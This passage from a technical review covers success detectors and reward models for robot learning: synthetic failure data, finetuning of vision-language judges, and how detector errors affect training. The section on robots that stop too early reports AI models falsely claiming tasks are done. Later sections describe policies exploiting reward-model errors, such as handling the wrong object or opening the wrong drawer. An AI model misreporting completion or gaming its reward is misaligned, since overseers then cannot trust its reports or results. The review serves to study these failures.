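ROSIE directly tests repainted images as training data for a CLIP success detector on a real robot. Yu and colleagues started with 22,764 recordings of a robot placing objects in empty drawers. They made one altered set with chip bags painted into the drawers and another with soda cans, each as large as the original set. They finetuned CLIP on the originals, with and without the altered sets.

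They measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Test recordings | Originals only | Plus chip bags | Plus chip bags and cans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes (76 episodes) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Cluttered drawers (58 episodes) | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Repainting tripled the score on cluttered drawers without affecting familiar scenes. The final detector was still not very good. If half the episodes were successes, a detector that labelled everything a success would score 0.67.

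This test is also easier than an unseen task because the task stays the same and only the surroundings change. If the generator fails to paint a can into the drawer, the original label is still correct, whereas a failed repaint in the red-cube example makes the label wrong.

ROSIE can also create new tasks for a policy. Yu and colleagues used it to edit 779 recordings of a robot putting cans away, replacing the drawers with metal sinks. The robot then put cans into a real sink in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with none before. It had never practised with a sink, but it could already pick up a can and lower it into something. Yu and colleagues note that ROSIE doesn't create new motions.

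### Simulated failures

Any image of another task can serve as a failure example for an unseen task, but most of these failures are obvious. A detector also needs near misses, such as a cube that has just slipped off the stack, and simulators can produce these in large numbers.

In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) altered successful simulated episodes in seven ways, such as making the gripper fail to close, let go too early, turn to the wrong angle or pick up the wrong object. They used the simulator's success check to identify which changes made the task fail. This gave them 49,000 image–question pairs from 79 tasks, which they used to finetune a generative vision-language model with 13 billion parameters.

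The model's yes/no answers were right 70% of the time on ten new tasks in the same simulator, 100% on 130 examples from ManiSkill, and 64% on recordings of a real robot. GPT-4o, given five examples in its prompt, scored 61%, 97% and 57% on the same three sets. The perfect ManiSkill score may be less impressive than it looks, because the untuned model scored only 2% there. This suggests that nearly all the examples were failures and that always answering "no" would have scored almost as well.

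In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) combined simulated failures with real recordings. They considered image editing too physically unreliable for the real recordings, so they changed the instruction instead, for example by swapping a preposition. They also replaced some final images with the first image, so that nothing appeared to have happened. Lee and colleagues also rewrote instructions, and cut successful videos short.

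Changing the captions of existing images is easy and requires no synthetic images, but it mainly produces examples of failure, and a detector for an unseen task also needs examples of success. For instance, pairing an image of a green cube on a blue cube with the caption "The blue cube is on the green cube" gives CLIP a useful example of failure, but CLIP still has no image of a blue cube on a green cube.

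The *Guardian* experiments show how well each kind of data transfers. The figures are accuracies, averaged over judging robots' plans and judging their actions:

| Finetuning data | Simulated test | Altered real recordings | Average of three outside real-world tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| Simulated only | 82% | 70% | 69% |
| Real only | 65% | 86% | 72% |
| Both | 85% | 88% | 82% |

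Each source helped mainly on its own kind of image, and only the combination clearly improved results on other kinds. The combined set was also the largest, so part of the gain may come from its size. CLIP with a small added classifier, trained on the same data, judged only 42–52% of actions correctly on the outside tests. More synthetic failures therefore don't guarantee a good CLIP detector, although recognising failures by unfamiliar robots is much harder than recognising a new stack on a familiar table.

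Simulated failures can have wrong labels too. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that a gripper aimed slightly off target sometimes picks up the object anyway. They discard such episodes automatically, for example if the object moved noticeably after a planned miss. Their model estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding failures to its training data cut the average error from 0.131 to 0.081. The test included similar failures, which favours the model trained on them. The error was about three times larger on recordings of real robots than in the main simulator.

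Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that altered successes can't represent the failures that arise when a robot reacts to its own mistakes. When three reward models ranked real robot attempts, they agreed with people on 72–77% of pairs for picking and placing, but only 52–62% for using tools. One of the three was GPT-5, prompted without any reward training, so synthetic failures can't be the only cause of the lower agreement. Tian and colleagues call for more real failures as well as better synthetic ones.

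Pacaud and colleagues are more optimistic about simulated failures. They labelled three failures by a trained policy on each of 92 simulated tasks and found a mix of failure types similar to that in their synthetic data. This supports their choice of failure types, but two failures of the same type can look very different.

### Generated video

A world model is a video generator that predicts what a camera would see if the robot made certain movements. It can show new events without a hand-built simulator, which makes it more flexible than repainting. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), generated video offers realistic variety, but nothing verifies its physics.

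*FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) uses a world model to transfer failures from one recording to another. In one example, a real robot drops a reel outside a bin. Given the robot's movements and the opening image of a successful episode, the world model generates a video of the drop in that episode's scene.

From 108 attempts, they selected 75 clips that showed a failure. Of these, 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one. If they had labelled every attempt by its intended outcome, up to 39 of the 108 labels (36%) would have been wrong. Instead, they labelled what each video showed, and people checked the results.

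Adding the 75 clips to 66 real training episodes raised the number of failures a detector caught in new real recordings from 28 to 33 out of 36. The number of successful episodes with a false alarm fell from five to none out of 41. The clips more than doubled the number of positive training examples, so the result doesn't show that a generated failure is worth as much as a real one. In a second experiment, placing test tubes in a rack remained difficult, with accuracy rising from 50% to 54% for one model and staying at 59% for another.

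World models also tend to show robots succeeding when they should fail. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested movements that should cause failure, such as letting go of an object too early, and found this "optimism bias" to be widespread across 12 model configurations. In an example from *WoVR* (2026), the world model shows a successful grasp while the real robot misses.

Generated videos can show movements succeeding that would fail in reality. This is a serious problem for training a policy, which could learn to repeat those movements. It is less serious for a detector if the labels describe what is visible, because a generated video of a successful grasp is still a valid example of a grasp.

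### Is it easier to render the new task?

The 2024 test used simulators, which could probably have generated the missing images. A program could place a red cube on a green one, render the scene and write the caption from the cubes' coordinates. Di Palo and colleagues' program wrote captions this way in 2023.

Rendered images have labels that are correct by construction, and the rendering program can create any relation, including "left of", as well as near misses, such as a red cube leaning against a green one. The arm still has to appear in realistic positions in both successes and failures, or CLIP might learn that an absent gripper means success.

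The 2024 test makes more sense as a stand-in for a real robot, where the scene can't be rearranged in code. For this reason, Di Palo and colleagues estimated depth and the other maps from ordinary images, although a simulator could have provided exact ones. They didn't compare repainted images with rendered ones. Training one copy of CLIP on 100 repainted images and another on 100 rendered images, then testing both on the same real images, would show which source is better.

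On a real robot, repainting keeps the actual table, lighting and camera, which a simulator can only imitate. But a single-image detector needs only pictures of the result, so a person can also stack a red cube on a green one by hand and photograph them with the robot's camera. This is probably the quickest and most reliable option for one new task whose objects are already in the room.

Repainting makes more sense when new tasks come up often and nobody is there to stage them, or when the new objects aren't available yet. The 5,079 edits with Qwen-Image-3.0 cost only about 643 yuan, or 0.13 yuan each. Repainting requires existing robot recordings of the same arrangement with similarly shaped objects, and someone should check a sample of the results, especially frames in which the gripper hides part of the object.

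## Do larger vision-language models still need finetuning?

Large generative vision-language models can often tell whether a robot has completed its task without finetuning. On recordings from unfamiliar sources, finetuned models have often done no better than their base models. Finetuning still helps when the robot and its tasks are the same as in training, and it can make a small model fast and accurate enough to use as a reward model. Even the strongest models of late 2026 sometimes classify unfinished tasks as finished.

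### From frames to a verdict

Unlike CLIP, a generative model processes the frames and the question together, then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *OSCAR* (2026) uses one such model, GPT-5, to score videos of robot attempts. The prompt contains the instruction, 32 frames in order, and a request for a 1 or 0 for success, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason.

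The model doesn't have to write anything to give a verdict. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a judge with 27 billion parameters that reads ten frames of the attempt, plus the last frame from any other cameras. The program then looks only at the model's raw scores for two possible next tokens, z₁ for "true" and z₀ for "false". Apart from two tiny correction terms, the probability of success is

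p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z₁ − z₀)/T))

where T is a temperature of 0.9, chosen on labelled validation data. If "true" scores 1.8 higher than "false", p is about 0.88.

This removes two of CLIP's limits. The 0.88 is at least meant as a probability, unlike a similarity score, so 0.5 is the natural cut-off. Several frames can also show a change that a single frame can't. In an example from *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to lower the heat under a kettle. The knob ended up in the low-heat range, but comparing it with its starting position shows that the robot had turned the heat up. Extra cameras help when the gripper hides an object. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes combining overhead and wrist camera views over time as a requirement for judging success on most modern robots.

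### What a judgement costs

But the larger models are slower. CLIP needs about 5 milliseconds per frame. RoboJev takes 0.26 seconds per attempt on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and costs about 19 cents per 1,000 judgements, excluding the cost of handling the video. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 8.7 seconds per question for GPT-6 Astra in *MotorMind*.

Whether this matters depends on how often the robot needs a reward. Lee and colleagues trained a real arm for 6,000 steps in episodes of at most 70 steps, so there were at least 86 episodes. The waiting time for a run of that size would be:

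| Judge | Per judgement | One reward per episode | One reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.005 s | Under 1 s | 30 s |
| RoboJev | 0.26 s | 22 s | 26 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.7 s | 12 min | 14.5 h |

The three timings come from different hardware and different numbers of images, so they only show orders of magnitude. Even the slowest detector is fast enough to give a verdict at the end of each episode on a real robot, but it may be too slow to provide a reward at every step or to keep up with a simulator that produces thousands of episodes an hour.

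### Five demonstrations on a UR5 arm

An early study made finetuning look indispensable. Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, finetuned MiniGPT-4, which connects an image encoder to a language model with 13 billion parameters. The robot was a UR5, a common industrial arm, and its two tasks were sweeping a green cloth to the left and putting a blue cup into a brown one. The model saw an image and a question and had to answer "Yes" or "No". Luo tested it on 100 new observations:

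| Training demonstrations | Cloth: balanced accuracy | Cloth: false positives | Cup: balanced accuracy | Cup: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 30% | 56% | 71% |
| 5 | 92% | 2% | 94% | 2% |
| 10 | 86% | 0% | 91% | 5% |
| 25 | 95% | 2% | 97% | 7% |

With only five demonstrations, the model went from a useless success detector to a good one. Its performance dipped at ten demonstrations, but this is probably noise because the test was small.

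But Luo notes that the untuned model in the first row scored so badly partly because it had trouble giving a yes/no answer at all, so its score doesn't cleanly measure what it could see. Finetuning taught it both the answer format and the task, and the study can't separate the two effects. Current models rarely need to be taught the format. Chen's starting model had already learned to give true/false decisions, and it reached 88% on a different arm before any robot-specific training.

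The test was also fairly easy. Luo labelled the last three images of each demonstration as successes and took the failures from earlier images, so the test included no attempts that went wrong. A model could do well by recognising where the arm is at the end of a demonstration.

Finetuning barely transferred to other settings. After training on 400 demonstrations from another dataset, Bridge, the model scored 52% on the cloth task because it classified almost everything as a failure. A model trained on two UR5 tasks could not judge two others. Training on the more varied Bridge data carried over better to unseen Bridge tasks, with 70% balanced accuracy compared with 88% on the training tasks. Rewording the question lowered the score by only 1 point, but changes to the image such as rotation, blur and brightness lowered it by 20.

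### Making failures for RoboReward

A general-purpose judge needs far more varied data, including failures, but most robot recordings show successes. Lee and colleagues used Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, and created failures by rewriting instructions and cutting videos short. For the new instructions, one model described a successful video, another proposed tasks that the video would fail or only partly satisfy, and a final check removed bad examples. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot was labeled as partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf" and as no success for "clean the pot on the stove".

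Lee and colleagues added recordings from RoboArena, where people had scored the real successes and failures of robot policies. The resulting 45,000 training examples have scores from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). They used these examples to finetune two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model, and called the results RoboReward. They then compared 22 models on 2,831 examples with human-checked labels and task descriptions that were not in the training data. They measured each model's average distance from the correct score, so answering 4 when the correct score is 5 counts as an error of 1.

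| Model | Average error, all data | Average error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, not finetuned | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, not finetuned | 1.032 | 0.929 |

The finetuned 8B model ranked first, ahead of much larger general models, although its lead over GPT-5 mini was small. Most of the test examples were made by the same relabelling and cutting process as the training data, which favours RoboReward. RoboArena is a better test because its failures occurred naturally. On RoboArena, finetuning the 8B model reduced the error by 0.08, about a third of the reduction on the full test.

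The invented failures were essential. When Lee and colleagues finetuned the 4B model without them, its error rose from 1.032 to 1.450. So finetuning on a dataset of mostly successes can be worse than not finetuning at all.

They also checked whether a more accurate judge trains a better robot. In simulation, the accuracy of a reward model and the success of the resulting policy had a correlation of 0.83. On the real arm, they compared three sources of reward, with 20 trials per task:

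| Reward from | Toy monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Training the arm with RoboReward closed much of the gap to training it with human rewards. But the only other model tested on the arm had ranked eleventh in the comparison of 22 models. The experiment didn't include GPT-5 mini, which had nearly matched RoboReward, so it doesn't show that a robot needs a finetuned reward model.

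*Large Reward Models* (2026) also compared an untuned judge with a finetuned one, on four real tasks with 60 trials each. It retrained policies by imitation, giving more weight to the parts of recordings that the judge scored highly. With untuned Qwen3-VL as the judge, success at pulling a tissue from a box rose from 8% to 95%, but success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%. With the finetuned judge, success rose on all four tasks. Average success rose from 34% to 48% with the untuned judge and to 65% with the finetuned one.

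### Familiar and unfamiliar robots

RoboJev shows most clearly where finetuning helps, because Chen tested the model on the same images before and after finetuning. Training used about 52,600 recordings. Larger models labeled roughly a fifth of them, and Chen kept only the labels on which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol confidently agreed.

The first test used 268 new attempts by the SO-101, a low-cost arm that also appears in the training data. Balanced accuracy rose from 88.1% to 95.2%. The second used 459 attempts from eight combinations of laboratory, robot and camera that were missing from the robot training. For this test, Chen's main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

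The four invented CLIP frames from the worked example show how to calculate AUROC. The successes scored 0.272 and 0.264, and the failures scored 0.267 and 0.255. The success scores higher in three of the four possible success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, so AUROC measures how well a judge separates successes from failures even if its threshold is badly placed.

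| Test | Measure | Before finetuning | After finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, all attempts | Balanced accuracy | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| SO-101, two unseen tasks | Balanced accuracy | 91.3% | 92.5% |
| Unfamiliar laboratories and robots | AUROC | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Unfamiliar laboratories and robots | Balanced accuracy | 79.4% | 78.2% |

Finetuning did not improve AUROC on unfamiliar robots. The small drop could be due to chance, but the result makes a real improvement unlikely.

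Removing a cable from a clip and placing a ring on a peg were not in the robot training, which added only one correct answer across the 80 attempts at these tasks. Most of the 7-point gain on the SO-101 must therefore have come from tasks the model had already trained on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, without finetuning and with only four frames each, scored 96.3% on the two unseen tasks.

After finetuning, the probabilities were also less reliable on unfamiliar robots than on the SO-101. They differed from the actual success rates by about 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 3 on the SO-101, and were often too low. The 0.5 cut-off may therefore need adjusting for a new robot.

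To limit forgetting, Chen added a loss term that penalised the model, on part of the data, for moving away from its original answers. A version without this term had an AUROC of only 0.847 on unfamiliar robots, though each version was trained only once. Using more frames also helped, as the released model's AUROC fell from 0.890 to 0.776 when it was given only the final frame from each camera.

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, found the same problem on a wider range of data. They collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources and tested 13 judges, including five finetuned to detect robot failures: RoboReward 8B, Guardian, ViFailback, RoboFAC and FailSense. All five scored below the models they were built from:

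| Finetuned judge | Balanced accuracy | Same model before finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 62.7% | 62.9% |
| RoboReward 8B | 61.9% | 67.5% |
| ViFailback | 58.7% | 67.5% |
| RoboFAC | 51.4% | 55.5% |
| FailSense | 50.3% | 50.6% |

Guardian nearly tied, but only because two of the sources were its own test sets. Without them, it scored 59.6%, against 63.9% for its starting model. RoboFAC's reported accuracy of 80.6% is misleading because 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures, so labeling every attempt a failure would have scored almost as well. On balanced data from the same source, RoboFAC labeled 58 of 60 attempts as failures.

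RoboReward's drop is compatible with its first place among 22 models because the two tests measure different things. RoboReward was trained to score attempts on a five-point scale, and a model's scores can be close to correct even if it puts the line between 4 and 5 in the wrong place.

Gemini 3 Flash, a general model from 2025, scored highest in FailBench, at 77%. Newer models may do better, but Chen's results suggest the improvement is small. On the unfamiliar robots, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 74% and 79% from four frames. Google's latest model for robots judges raw video instead of snapshots. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it assigns a frame to the correct fifth of a task 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

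### Better questions and closer views

If finetuning doesn't transfer, cropping is the simplest other way to improve a judge. Navasardyan and colleagues found that judges did well when success depended on which object had moved and poorly when it depended on contact. On precise assembly tasks, no model exceeded 60%. A peg that stops just short of its hole may differ from an inserted one by a few dozen pixels. The researchers had one model use four frames and the task description to mark the decisive region, then gave the judge only that region. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's average accuracy from 77.3% to 79.7%, and its accuracy in one set of simulated scenes from 69% to 80%. Small objects are therefore still a problem for models far larger than CLIP.

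Lyu and colleagues got a much larger gain by defining success more carefully. Their method, PROVE, leaves the judge's weights unchanged. The model first lists the conditions for success from the instruction alone. It revises the list after seeing the starting scene and a picture of the target object, and again after seeing a generated image of the finished task. It then checks the conditions using 18 real images from the last second of the attempt. The generated image never counts as evidence, because it may contain errors.

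The starting scene prevents a common mistake. Asked whether a robot has put an object in a cabinet, a model may insist that the door be closed, even if it was open to begin with. Lyu and colleagues compared several judges with human labels for 6,500 attempts in simulated kitchens:

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| The simulator's own success check | 69.1% |
| 8B model, no refined conditions | 82.5% |
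| GPT-6.1 Sol, no refined conditions | 86.1% |
| 8B model with PROVE's conditions | 96.8% |
| PROVE-Lite, a finetuned 4B model | 91.2% |

Better conditions improved results far more than a larger model did. The simulator also did surprisingly poorly, given that it has access to every object's exact position. Its code counted a mug lying on its side under a coffee machine as a success because the mug was close enough and the gripper was out of the way.

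The last row shows that speed is another reason to finetune. PROVE is too slow to judge thousands of attempts during policy training, so Lyu and colleagues trained a smaller model, PROVE-Lite, on PROVE's judgments, without any human labels. PROVE-Lite runs about 38 times as fast, and its judgments match people's more often than GPT-6.1 Sol's did without the refined conditions. Policies trained with PROVE-Lite as the reward succeeded 4.6 percentage points more often than those trained on the simulator's check. However, PROVE-Lite uses a fixed list of conditions for each of 65 actions, so a new kind of task would need a new list and probably new training.

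By contrast, *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) keeps its VLM judge frozen during reinforcement learning and reports better results than trained reward models on hard tasks learned from scratch.

### Robots that stop too early

General models now also control robots directly, which requires them to detect when a task is done. MotorMind uses one model, without finetuning, to plan, choose movements and check the results. Li and colleagues found that premature claims of completion, which they call "false done", were a major source of failure. They also tested models on 80 questions about whether a robot had completed a small step, such as grasping an object. GPT-6 Astra answered 82.5% correctly. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the faster model that normally runs MotorMind, answered 65% correctly at 0.28 seconds per question. Removing the separate checking step lowered the robot's success rate from 66.7%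 to 60%.

The share of success claims that are false varies widely between benchmarks. *CodeActionBench* (2026) gave each model 75 attempts. GPT-6 Astra claimed success 57 times and was wrong 3 times (5%), while Claude Opus 5 claimed success 49 times and was wrong 13 times (27%). In *RoboARCade* (2026), 33–38% of Astra's claims were false, depending on the set-up, and 60% of Opus's. Task difficulty probably explains part of the difference between benchmarks. When a robot fails more often, there are more failures to mistake for successes, so a larger share of the model's claims will be false even if it recognizes failures equally well.

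Models also differ in how they respond to failure. When GPT-6 Astra failed a robot task in *ICLWorld* (2026), it gave up in 76% of cases and declared the task done in 24%. Claude Opus 5.5 more often declared completion. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that agents running either model often falsely claimed completion, even when the failure was visible. They also found that checking each action separately does not guarantee that the whole task is complete.

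An outside judge can also be too strict. With OSCAR's prompt, which allows a score of 1 "only if the task is fully completed", GPT-5 rejected 45 of 50 real failures but accepted only 33 of 50 successes. Its balanced accuracy of 78% is close to that of the best judge in FailBench, where the strongest open model tended to label doubtful cases as successes. These two kinds of error have very different consequences for a robot that learns from its own attempts.

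## How reliable must a detector be before a robot can learn from it?

A robot can learn from a detector if most of the detected successes are real and the false positives don't all reward the same wrong behaviour. A robot that rarely succeeds needs a detector with a lower false-positive rate. If the robot succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a detector with a balanced accuracy above 90% can still produce detections of success that are false 98% of the time. In experiments from 2026, robots using reward models that had looked accurate before training learned to act on the wrong object.

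### When successes are rare

Suppose a robot makes 10,000 attempts, of which 10 succeed, and its detector recognises 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. The detector's balanced accuracy is 92.5%. It accepts 9 of the 10 successes and about 500 of the 9,990 failures, so only 9 of the about 509 attempts it accepts are successes, a precision of 1.8%.

If π is the share of attempts that succeed, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

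precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With recall fixed at 90%, the formula gives:

| Attempts that succeed | Precision at a 5% false-positive rate | False-positive rate needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 10% |
| 20% | 82% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.01% |

The top row corresponds to a balanced test like the one Di Palo and colleagues used in 2024. A robot that starts from a pretrained policy may be near the second row, while one that explores at random may be near the bottom.

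A small test can't show that a detector is good enough for the bottom row. If the detector accepts none of n failures, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With the 50 failures in each 2024 test set, that upper bound is 6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 failures with no errors.

Checking every frame makes false rewards more likely if a single accepted frame earns a reward. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per frame, a failed episode of 100 frames would have about a 10% chance of a false reward if the errors were independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real chance would be lower, but judging only the end of an episode is still safer.

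### Copying false successes

The robot in *Diffusion Augmented Agents* imitates the episodes that its detector accepts, so it also copies every failure that the detector labels a success. In the case above, about 500 of the 509 accepted episodes would be failures.

Whether the robot can recover depends on which failures the detector accepts. Suppose the robot copies the accepted episodes perfectly, so each behaviour is as common in its next attempts as it was among those episodes. If the detector accepts 90% of successes and a random 5% of failures, each round multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by 0.90/0.05, or 18. Now suppose instead that the red cube touches the green one on the table in 5% of failures, and that the detector accepts all of these failures and rejects the rest.

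| Share of attempts that succeed | Random false positives | False positives from one behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| After one round | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| After two rounds | 24% | 1.6% |
| After three rounds | 85% | 1.4% |

Both detectors start with the same balanced accuracy and precision. With the second, the robot learns to put the cubes side by side, because the detector always accepts that placement but rejects a tenth of real stacks. Stacking therefore slowly becomes rarer. The 85% is optimistic, because a real policy might learn nothing from nine good examples among 500 bad ones.

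Language models show the same pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers, many of which used the checkers to train language models. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but false positives that a model could learn to trigger sometimes made training collapse. In one study, accuracy on maths problems rose from 5% to 72% with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, and to 76% with correct rewards. In another, a checker that wrongly rewarded "python" in an answer drove accuracy down to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

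For random errors, the survey gives the factor by which the average learning signal shrinks:

J = r − f

J equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus one, which is 0.85 in the robot example. Balanced accuracy is therefore a reasonable guide to the average signal if errors are random, although rare successes make that signal very noisy. It doesn't show whether a policy can learn to exploit the detector's errors.

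### How many wrong labels can imitation tolerate?

DIAL, the method that uses finetuned CLIP to caption old robot recordings, offers a real test of imitation with wrong labels. Xiao and colleagues turned CLIP's scores into probabilities over 18,719 candidate captions. They then kept either the top few captions for each recording or only those above a minimum probability. People checked the accuracy of the captions on a sample of recordings, and the robot tried each resulting policy 80 times on unfamiliar instructions:

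| Captions kept | Relabelled episodes | Caption accuracy | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 800,000 | 57.0% | 35.0% |
| Top 3 | 240,000 | 65.3% | 48.8% |
| Probability of at least 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9% | 40.0% |
| Top 1 | 80,000 | 68.0% | 50.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8% | 60.0% |
| Probability of at least 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0% | 56.3% |

Without any relabelled episodes, the policy succeeded 42.5% of the time. Adding 800,000 episodes with poor captions didn't improve on that, but adding 38,516 with better captions clearly did. The best two results differ by only three successes in 80 trials, which is too few to conclude that the strictest rule discarded too much. The difference between 60% and 35% is 20 successes, which is hard to attribute to chance.

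Almost a third of the captions that the best policy learned from were wrong, but these errors are less harmful than false successes in a robot's own attempts. DIAL's recordings show people steering the robot competently, so a wrong caption links a useful movement to the wrong sentence, whereas a false success may be a movement that achieves nothing. The policy also trained on the original recordings with their original instructions, which would have diluted the errors.

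### Chasing an overrated score

If the reward is a continuous score, learning pushes the policy towards whatever the detector overrates. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from a door-opening task in Meta-World. The arm moved to where the gripper should end up after opening the door, without touching the handle. It got stuck there and never produced a successful attempt to learn from.

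They tested ten tasks with different rewards, using five runs per task:

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Score from LIV, a CLIP-like model trained for robotics, alone | 0% |
| Simulator's success signal alone | 37% |
| Success signal plus LIV score | 28% |
| Success signal plus CLIP score | 38% |
| Success signal plus LIV score, with FuRL's corrections | 76% |
| Success signal plus CLIP score, with FuRL's corrections | 70% |

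Even with a true success signal, adding the LIV score lowered success on door opening from 50% to zero. The true signal couldn't help because the arm never reached the state that would have triggered it. CLIP's score was less harmful but brought almost no average gain.

FuRL corrects the score by training two small networks on top of the frozen embeddings, so that frames from successful attempts score higher than frames from failed ones. A second policy, trained without the score, takes turns controlling the arm and can move it out of a bad position. The results are good, but the method relies on the simulator's success signal, which a robot that needs a detector doesn't have. When a generative model was the only source of reward, Gumbsch and colleagues found that predicted rewards rose but the robot never completed its task.

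### Adding false positives on purpose

The FuRL experiments can't separate the effect of false positives from the effects of the score's other faults. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* deliberately added false positives in the first rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must fetch a key before leaving through a door. The experiment took the player's position directly from the game, so it used no image recognition. All the agents in the table also received a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states.

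| Reward added to the exploration bonus | Agents that reached the exit | Speed of learning (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.55 |
| Correct reward for each step | 100% | 0.61 |
| Small rewards near each target as well | 73% | 0.18 |
| Rewards for steps in any order | 17% | 0.05 |

An agent with no added reward is like one whose detector misses every success, and it did better than both agents with false positives. When agents could earn rewards for later steps without completing the earlier ones, they kept heading for the door without the key.

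The paper also reports results for agents trained with real CLIP detectors, including one with 98% precision in Crafter. Agents with CLIP rewards scored at most 13 in Crafter, compared with 17 for ordinary reinforcement learning without them. The detector was tested on recordings of expert play, which contain few of the odd situations that a learning agent gets into, so it may have given more false positives during training. But the agents' fixed list of instructions also suited Crafter badly, so false positives don't explain the whole gap.

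### When do missed successes matter?

Missed successes usually slow down learning. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, a perfect detector gives a reward about once every 1,000 attempts. With 90% recall, the average wait rises to about 1,111 attempts, and with 50% to 2,000. This is why Di Palo and colleagues (2023) preferred a strict threshold.

That reasoning fails if the detector rarely gives a reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents without the exploration bonus never reached the exit unaided but always did with correct rewards, so a detector that missed every success would have left them unable to reach it. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) therefore recommends high precision with enough recall to provide a useful signal.

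Learning can also fail if the detector's misses follow a pattern. Suppose a detector misses every stack where the gripper hides the lower cube. If the robot can move its gripper away, it may learn to do so. But if the cube is hidden because of where it started, the robot gets no reward for stacking from there and may never learn to. One checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey wrongly rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% for the easiest quarter. With such a detector, a robot's successes would go unrewarded most often on the tasks where it most needed help.

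When the number of attempts is limited, misses can worsen the final policy as well as slow learning. One study in the survey compared two code checkers with the same J of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were misses and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a correct checker. Random misses therefore lowered the score nearly as much as random false positives. The stronger reason to prefer misses is that a policy earns no reward for causing them.

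### Robots that learned to use the wrong object

False positives that follow a pattern are a practical problem for current reward models. *Robometer* compared its own model with RoboReward during reinforcement learning on a real arm that had to move a bowl. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the arm handled a different object. Of the 51 successes RoboReward detected, 45 were false, while all 18 that Robometer detected were real. The arm's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer. In a two-stage task, RoboReward counted corn dropped near a pot as corn in the pot, and the arm didn't improve.

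Robometer's clean record did not carry over to other tasks. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used Robometer to train a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers. Success rose from 17% to 27%, but the share of attempts in which the arm failed by opening the upper drawer also rose, from 14% to 25%. The success rate alone would have suggested that training was going well. When the arm was trained with the simulator's own success signal instead, success rose slightly more and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

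They then ran the policies on a real arm, with 120 trials for each row:

| Reward used in simulated training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's success signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

An accuracy check before training would not have revealed the problem. On the initial policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.85. But it was only 0.54 for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures, and about 0.91 for telling successes from all other failures. Wrong-drawer failures made up 17% of failures, so the overall figure was

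0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Most failures were easy to recognise because the arm had achieved little, and they hid the poor result on the failures that mattered.

Luo and colleagues explain the rise in both outcomes with a standard result for training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy changes the probability of each attempt τ according to

p_new(τ) ∝ p_old(τ) exp(R(τ)/β)

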